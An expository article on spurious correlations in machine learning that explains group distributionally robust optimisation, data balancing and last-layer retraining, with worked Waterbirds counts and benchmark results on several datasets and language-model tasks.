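# Pessimistic training against spurious correlations in machine learning

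## Spurious correlations and the idea of training for the worst case

A spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In photographs, cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) can tell the two animals apart fairly well from the colour of the ground alone, but it then misclassifies a cow in the desert. Training usually minimises the average error over the training examples, and a model that relies on the ground can do very well by that measure. Pessimistic training instead minimises the worst-case error, which is the largest error over some stated set of possibilities.

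The same failure occurs in medical imaging. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. The model had learned to find a small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so it helped to predict how common the disease was among the patients. The token has nothing to do with lungs, and it might not help at all at a fourth hospital.

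### Core and spurious features

A core feature, such as the animal itself or the state of the lung, determines the label and keeps predicting it when the setting changes. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) models the input as a core part and a spurious part side by side, such as a boat and the blue background behind it.

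In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it would do harm. These tests can give a different answer from the statistical definition. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted one from the other would keep working. Work on worst-case training mostly relies on the test of generalisation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2019) describes spurious correlations as "misleading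 heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold".

Other names for the subject include shortcut learning, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses three of the subject's names in its title.

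Average training, whose textbook name is empirical risk minimisation or ERM, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x_i,y_i)$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training inputs with its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. If both predict the label, which one the model relies on depends on which is easier to learn. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that neural networks tend to learn the simpler pattern, which is often the background. This is not a mistake by the standard of average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves, for a regression model, that relying on the spurious part can lower the error on new data of the same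 kind as the training set. This reliance becomes a problem when the data change.

### A worked example

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the spurious feature is the background (water or land). In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on robustness without group labels, lists the resulting counts.

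| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell is a group, meaning all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. (The counts in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, are the same four numbers, but with the names of the birds and of the backgrounds both swapped. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group.)

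Suppose one classifier uses only the background. It calls every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird, so it correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It gets the other 240 wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. Suppose a second classifier uses the bird itself and gets 90% of every group right. Its average and worst-group accuracy are both 90%.

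If the loss counts errors, average training picks the background classifier because its average error is 5.0%, compared with 10% for the bird classifier. Worst-case training picks the bird classifier because its worst-case error is 10%, compared with 100% for the background classifier.

Which classifier is better depends on the share of future images in which bird and background conflict, written $m$. The background classifier's accuracy will be $1-m$ and the bird classifier's will be 90% for any $m$, so the bird classifier is better when $m$ exceeds 10%. In the training set $m$ is 5%. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird evenly over both backgrounds, which makes $m$ 50% and would leave the background classifier right half the time. Worst-case training favors the bird classifier without requiring an estimate of $m$. If future images are just like the training data,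 this choice lowers accuracy by five points, giving about 480 errors where the background classifier makes 240.

Real networks fall somewhere between the two imaginary classifiers. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, in the ordinary way, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Their slides give error rates of 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The network therefore recognises many birds on mismatched backgrounds, but errs far more often on them than on the rest. The average is high in good part because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Weighting the four groups equally would put average accuracy near 83%.

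### The four standard datasets

Most comparisons of methods use three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group is blond men. Gender alone is a weak predictor of the label. From the counts in Idrissi and colleagues, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier given only the gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond", which would be right 85% of the time. The danger is that a model will use the hair but also treat a male face as evidence against "blond".

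Each example in the crowdsourced MultiNLI dataset is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word (*no*, *never*, *nobody* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Of the pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest group consists of pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of these words in the second sentence, which makes MultiNLI a rather different problem from Waterbirds.

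CivilComments contains comments on online articles. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, tracks eight identities and splits each by label, which gives 16 groups. Splitting by label matters because a model could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The 16 groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention "other religions", with 520 examples in a test set of 133,782. Idrissi and colleagues describe a coarser version that researchers use for training, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.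 Its smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention none.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | toxic comments on other religions (520 in the test set) | 92.2% | 56.0% |

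The accuracies are for ordinary training to minimize average loss. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the last comes from *WILDS*. The gaps are large, but a gap alone does not prove that a spurious feature caused it. *WILDS* notes that some groups in CivilComments may be harder to classify for other reasons, for instance because human annotators disagree more about them. This is less of a concern for Waterbirds, because the researchers chose the backgrounds.

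Researchers also partly choose how to define the groups, and a worst-group score covers only the groups they define. The *Reproducibility study*, for example, turns every spurious feature into a yes-or-no label, even continuous ones such as object size, and considers one feature at a time, although several can affect a model at once.

### Two ways to lose the evidence

The 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds are a learner's evidence that the background is unreliable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the share of conflicting examples to describe how hard a problem is. When the share is above zero, as in all four standard datasets, the correlation is incomplete.

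When no training examples conflict with the correlation, the spurious and core features always agree, and no labelled example tells them apart. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, produced this situation by keeping only the two groups of Waterbirds in which bird and background match. On the counts above, that leaves 4,555 images. The background classifier gets all of them right, so it has no error on average or in the worst group. Reweighting the examples cannot help, because there are no conflicting examples to weight. Telling the features apart requires information from outside the labelled data. In the cows and camels example, the label of a single cow in the desert would be enough, and some methods are built around finding such a case.

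The evidence can also be present and make no difference. Large neural networks can often interpolate, or fit every training example perfectly, so that the training loss is close to zero. Losses are never negative, so if the average loss is $\varepsilon$, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data can have a loss of at most $\varepsilon/p$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, $p$ is about 1.2%, so their loss is at most about 86 times the average. This bound goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so a network that interpolates has already minimised the worst-group loss on the training set, whichever features it uses. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the first three datasets got at least 99.9% of even their worst group right in training, but did as badly as the table shows on new examples. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa,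 Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes such networks as memorising the minority examples, meaning that they fit those particular images using patterns that do not carry over to others of the same kind.

### The general form

All versions of pessimistic training share one shape:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in U}\ L(\theta,u).$$

$U$ is a set of possibilities, and $L(\theta,u)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ if possibility $u$ is the true one. Training for the worst case prepares the model as if an opponent, having seen it, picked the possibility in $U$ with the highest loss. Versions of this idea differ in what $U$ contains.

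It may contain mixes of data. The future might bring more waterbirds on land than the training set did, and $U$ is then an uncertainty set, a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions. The method is distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

DRO is much older than its use on neural networks. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. If $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of every mixture of known groups, the formula simplifies to the largest group loss, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. This special case is group DRO, for which Sagawa and colleagues supplied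 a training algorithm.

$U$ may instead contain explanations of the data. Under complete correlation, "the label follows the animal" and "the label follows the background" fit every training example equally well. A learner that is pessimistic about explanations keeps every rule that fits and evaluates its predictions by their worst loss if any one of those rules were true. For an image of a cow in the desert, the two rules give different labels, so no label satisfies both. If the learner must give a probability, one half minimizes the worst-case loss under the usual logarithmic loss.

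The third possibility is that $U$ contains rewards. A reward model is a model trained to score outputs or actions in place of the judgement of people, and several reward models may fit the same human judgements while disagreeing about new cases. Pessimism then means choosing the behaviour whose lowest score across the set is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of behaving and $R$ the set of plausible rewards. This is the same form with the sign reversed, since a high reward is a low loss.

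Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix, even when the odds on the second might be as good or better. This shows that ambiguity aversion is common, but not that it is wise. The worked example gives a stronger reason to plan for the worst case, which is that a developer who does not know $m$ can still choose a model that will do tolerably well at any value of $m$.

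"Pessimistic" is a neutral description of the method, but calling it "too pessimistic" is an objection to the choice of $U$. If $U$ contains only the training distribution, the general form reduces to average training. If $U$ contains every distribution over the training examples, the worst case is the single example with the highest loss, and one mislabelled photograph could determine the model. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups partly for this reason, warning that broader sets can give "overly pessimistic" models, fitted to distributions that are unlikely to occur. Groups narrow the set a great deal, but with the four groups of Waterbirds, $U$ still includes a distribution in which every image shows a waterbird in a forest. A developer may reasonably doubt that preparing for that case is worth losing five points of accuracy.

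## The case for minimising the loss of the worst known group

When a developer suspects that the background will mislead a bird classifier, Sagawa and colleagues argue for building that knowledge into training, since the average loss does not reflect it. The developer uses the spurious feature to define the groups and trains the model to minimise the loss on the worst group. A model that relies on the background then does badly on the training objective.

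The developer only has to say which correlation might not hold. New images don't need group labels, because the labels are used only in the training loss. However, the method requires a record of the spurious feature for every training example, and it does not protect against a feature that the developer failed to name.

Each group has to combine a label with a value of the spurious feature. Suppose the developer grouped Waterbirds by type of bird alone. The classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 184 of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds, or 5.0% of each. Its worst-group error would therefore be 5.0%, which is better than that of a classifier that uses the bird and errs 10% of the time. Grouping by both bird and background puts the 240 images where the two conflict into two separate groups, and the background classifier is always wrong on those groups.

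When the groups are groups of people, fairness is another argument for minimising the worst group's loss. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, link this objective to the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. This argument does not depend on spurious correlations, so it would apply even if future data were certain to look like the training data.

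### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Suppose there are $m$ groups, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$. The training data are one mixture of these groups, and the data after deployment may be another. Group DRO takes every possible mixture as its uncertainty set:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1\Big\}.$$

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$. Drawing an example from a mixture amounts to picking group $g$ with probability $q_g$ and then drawing an example from that group, so the expected loss on the mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. The DRO problem becomes

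$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

For a fixed model, this sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The problem simplifies to

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose a half-trained network has a loss of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 1.2 on landbirds on water, 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. Its average loss on the training mixture is about 0.19, because the two groups with high loss are small. The average is 0.875 on an equal mixture of the four groups and 1.6 on an equal mixture of the two conflicting groups. It reaches 2.0 only when every example is a waterbird on land. The average loss is linear in the group weights, which form a simplex (with four groups, a tetrahedron whose corners are the pure groups), and a linear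 function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner.

Older work on DRO usually took $\mathcal{Q}$ to be all distributions within some distance of the training data. The set used in group DRO extends much further, but in far fewer directions. With four groups, three proportions determine the mixture, and the developer has chosen the groups.

The restriction has a drawback, because it lets the mixture change but not the groups themselves. *TPO* (2026), a paper on training language models from human preferences, criticises it for this reason and adds shifts within each group to the uncertainty set. In Waterbirds, every land background is a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. No mixture of the four groups includes a waterbird in a desert, so a low worst-group loss does not guarantee a low loss on such an image.

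The maximum is also unaffected by smaller losses, so group losses of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1 count the same as losses of 1.4, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.4. If waterbirds on land were so hard to recognise that no model could get their loss below 1.5, the losses of the other three groups could rise to 1.5 without making the objective worse. Training would not necessarily produce such a model.

### The online algorithm

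The most direct way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst group, train on it for a step, and repeat. Networks train on small random batches, however, and a batch gives only a noisy estimate of each group's loss, so the choice of worst group can jump around. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in some settings with an earlier algorithm that picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each iteration has four steps:

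1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

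Steps 2 and 3 move the mixture towards the groups where the model does badly, and step 4 improves the model on the current mixture. Because step 1 picks all groups equally often, the gradient steps lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$ on average. Even with the extra bookkeeping, training takes within 5% of the usual time for the same number of passes through the data.

Other versions, including the one that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use as a starting point, update all the weights at once:

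$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}.$$

Here is one such update for the half-trained network above, with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor $e^{0.5L_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.051 | 0.157 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.822 | 0.272 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.406 |
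| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.105 | 0.165 |

If the losses stayed fixed, waterbirds on land would have 87% of the weight after five updates and 98% after ten. In training, as the group gains weight, the gradient steps mainly lower its loss. Once that loss falls below the weighted average of all the groups' losses, the group's weight starts to shrink. If the process settles, the groups that still have weight have about equal losses.

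Average training, by comparison, fixes the weights at each group's share of the training set, which for waterbirds on land is 0.012. Under the new weights, one photograph of a waterbird on land counts about 160 times as much as one of a landbird on land, since its group has 2.6 times the weight and 1/62 as many images. A few odd or mislabelled photographs among the 56 could therefore have a large effect. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive to noisy minority examples early in training, and keeps the weights equal for the first few passes through the data before letting them change.

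The exponential has a justification beyond convenience. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, show that weights proportional to $e^{\eta L_g}$ solve a softened version of the worst-case problem, one that rewards the opponent for spreading its weight over several groups. The softened objective is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{g=1}^{m} e^{\eta L_g(\theta)},$$

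which is never below the worst group's loss and never more than $(\log m)/\eta$ above it. With four groups and $\eta=10$, the difference is at most 0.14. A small $\eta$ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a large one concentrates them on the worst group. The update in the table gives exactly the weights for $\eta=0.5$, and repeating it on unchanged losses has the same effect as raising $\eta$.

### The convergence guarantee

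With the mixture and the model each responding to the other, it is not obvious that the process converges. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it does for one class of problems. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, and let the error $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one:

$$\varepsilon_T=\max_g L_g(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta).$$

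Then the expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\big)}{T}}.$$

The constant $B_\Theta$ is an upper limit on the size of the parameters, $B_\nabla$ on how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $B_\ell$ on the loss itself. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps. Real problems may need far fewer, since the bound is an upper limit on the error.

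The theorem's main condition is that the loss is convex in the parameters, so the loss at the midpoint between any two settings of the parameters is no higher than the average of the losses at those two settings. The loss is convex for logistic regression but not for deep networks, where averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. The theorem therefore does not cover deep networks, which are what people mostly use the algorithm to train, and the case for using it there rests on experiments.

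Even in the convex case, the guarantee applies to the distributions from which the algorithm draws its examples. If a developer draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only the worst group's training loss. That group's loss on new examples may be much higher, so the method needs regularisation (restraints that stop a network from fitting every training example).

### The comparison with average training

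In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that made group DRO a standard method. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They tuned group DRO and average training over the same grid of settings, which for the image datasets meant three strengths of penalty on large parameter values. For every model, they kept the version from whichever pass through the data gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Group DRO also had an adjustment for group size to tune, which makes no difference to average training. To limit this advantage, they tried the adjustment at only one penalty strength.

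| Dataset | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO | Average accuracy, average training | Average accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 28, 41 and 11 points, and average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4. The standard deviations of the worst-group figures are 1.1 to 3.7 points, so chance in the choice of test examples cannot explain the gains, though these standard deviations do not include variation between training runs. Tuning alone raised the worst-group accuracy of average training by only 3.7, 6.7 and 0.7 points over the default settings.

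According to the Waterbirds row, the group DRO model should be right at least 91.4% of the time on any mixture of the four groups, whereas the other model could drop to 63.7%. But if the future mixture matches the training set, the group DRO model would make about 650 errors in every 10,000 images, compared with 300 for the other model.

The comparison makes group DRO look better than it otherwise would, because the Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way to get stable settings for all the methods, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training data. The table also leaves out the simplest alternative, giving the groups equal weight in training, which came within six points of group DRO on both image datasets.

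Group DRO has performed reasonably well since then. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, it improved biased models by a fairly consistent margin across datasets and generally did better than retraining only a network's last layer on a small subset of the data. According to the study, this is probably because group DRO can change all of the network's parameters and uses the whole training set. Sometimes it corrected only some of the errors. On one version of the Squares dataset, the biased model got nearly all the minority examples wrong, and group DRO corrected about half of them but lowered accuracy on the majority.

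### Group DRO in language models

Recent work on language models has adopted the objective, often with groups unrelated to spurious features. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats each reasoning task as a group. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the model more likely to give the answers that scored above the average for that prompt. The "group" in GRPO is the set of answers to one prompt, not a group in the sense used in group DRO.

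Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on three tasks: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). Strict worst-case weights worked poorly. The weight of the worst task quickly rose to nearly 1 and stayed there until another task became worse, and training almost entirely ignored Countdown after the early steps. This is the weakness of the maximum described above. To counter it, they base each task's weight on both the model's performance and how fast that performance is improving.

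They also had to base the weights on rewards instead of the GRPO loss. That loss can be zero both when all the answers to a prompt are right and when all are wrong, so it cannot be used to distinguish a mastered task from a hopeless one. Such prompts also contribute nothing to the gradient. In one run, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the examples that affected the model. A new sampler corrects this by drawing prompts until the mix of useful ones matches the intended weights.

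The table gives accuracy on the worst task. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that already discards prompts that produce no gradient and draws new ones.

| Model and tasks | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, three tasks | 30.3% | 52.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, nine tasks | about 30% | about 40% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, ARC and science questions | 15.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% |

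In the three-task experiment, emphasising the worst task helped, but using the sampler to make sure that every task contributed its intended share helped more. The sampler with fixed equal weights reached 54.6%, accounting for 24 of the 28.5 points gained over GRPO. Adaptive weights without the sampler reached 41.9%, and average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.9%.

Panaganti and colleagues, at Tencent, sort prompts into bins by difficulty, using an estimate of how often the model finds at least one right answer in eight attempts. They re-sort the prompts as the model improves, and give exponentially more weight to bins with a higher recent loss. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of eight answers to a test question was correct. Compared with GRPO, their method raised this rate from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter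 model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model.

These gains are in overall performance and are weak evidence for the worst-case objective. A second method in the same paper does not change the weights but gives some bins more attempts per prompt, within the same total budget, and its results are about as good (56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%). The bin weights also depend on a loss built from the GRPO objective, so the criticism of that signal in *Multi-Task GRPO* seems to apply here. A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark did measure the worst group, where single-attempt accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with plain group DRO and 39.6% with a version that smooths each group's loss over time. The plain version concentrated on about 12 groups and the smoothed version on about 24.

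Group DRO also had to be adapted for speech recognition. *CTC-DRO* (2025) treats languages as the groups and uses a modified group DRO. In all five sets of languages tested, this version had a lower error rate on the worst language than either ordinary training or plain group DRO.

The use closest to the original purpose is in a safety filter. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that block harmful requests to image generators. One filter, built on the small language model DistilBERT, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English and 32.4% in African American Vernacular English. Dialect is the spurious cue here, as the background is in the bird example. Kim, Choi and Kim fine-tuned the filter with group DRO on 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English with harmful or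 harmless content, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

Kim and colleagues' version of group DRO fills each batch equally from all the groups and replaces the average loss with the worst-group loss. To separate these effects, they also tested equal batches with the ordinary average loss, and they attribute most of the improvement to the batches. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared 19 methods for text classification, including group DRO, and likewise found that removing the correlation from the training data was a strong baseline.

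## The case for balancing the data instead

These results suggest that training on the worst case may be unnecessary. If the four groups of Waterbirds count equally in training, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds. The background classifier is then wrong half the time, so training on the average would pick the bird classifier.

### Four ways to balance

Idrissi and colleagues compared data balancing with group DRO. A developer can balance the groups by subsampling, which randomly discards examples from the larger groups once before training, or by reweighting, which keeps every example but draws those from the smaller groups more often. Either method can instead balance only the classes, which requires no record of the spurious feature.

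| Baseline | Effect on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Group subsampling | 56 images remain in each group, 224 in all |
| Group reweighting | a waterbird on land comes up 62 times as often as a landbird on land |
| Class subsampling | 1,113 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds remain |
| Class reweighting | a waterbird comes up 3.3 times as often as a landbird |

Only balancing the groups removes the correlation. Balancing the classes doesn't change the mix of backgrounds within each class, so about 95% of the birds still match their background.

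Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting resembles subsampling when training stops early. One pass of group reweighting through CelebA makes 162,770 draws, a quarter of them from the blond men. Each of the 1,387 blond men therefore appears about 29 times in that pass, while more than half of the people who are not blond don't appear at all.

### The comparison with group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on the two image datasets and BERT on the two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They kept the settings and the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so even average training relied on group labels for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in per cent.

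| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

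Group DRO has the highest mean, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group reweighting and group DRO both average 81.3%. The differences among these three methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

The figures for average training are 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the 2019 comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, which used a narrower search for settings, while those for group DRO are slightly lower. Group DRO's advantage over average training shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but barely changed on MultiNLI, from 11 to 10. Much of the original gain on images therefore seems to reflect how well average training was tuned in each study.

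Subsampling is also faster because it leaves so little data to train on. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. They also conclude that these benchmarks may be too easy. A task that a pretrained network can learn from 224 photographs is a weak test of methods meant to use thousands.

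### Retraining only the last layer

Discarding 95% of the photographs seems wasteful if most of them can still teach a network what birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks usually learn the core feature well from ordinary training on the unbalanced data. They attribute the problem mainly to the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers and gives the background too much weight.

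Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are the same size.

The third step is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the regression on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

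To check whether networks already learn the core feature, researchers trained them on versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds appeared on matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
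| 95% on matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation badly hurt performance on ordinary images but had almost no effect when the background was replaced with grey. Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was gone. However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that earlier training.

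An experiment without pretraining answers part of this objection. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, the spurious feature, and a picture that was harder to classify in its bottom half, the core feature. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When they agreed in every training image, this still worked if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. A network can therefore fail to learn a core feature that is much harder than the spurious one, and in that case a new last layer cannot recover it.

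On the standard datasets, DFR roughly matched the published results of group DRO. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | After DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits the last layer on group-labelled validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning. Fitting on this data helps most on Waterbirds, whose validation set is better balanced.

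Retraining the last layer has limits on larger problems too. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, following the shape only 21% of the time in one test. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that share to 34% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

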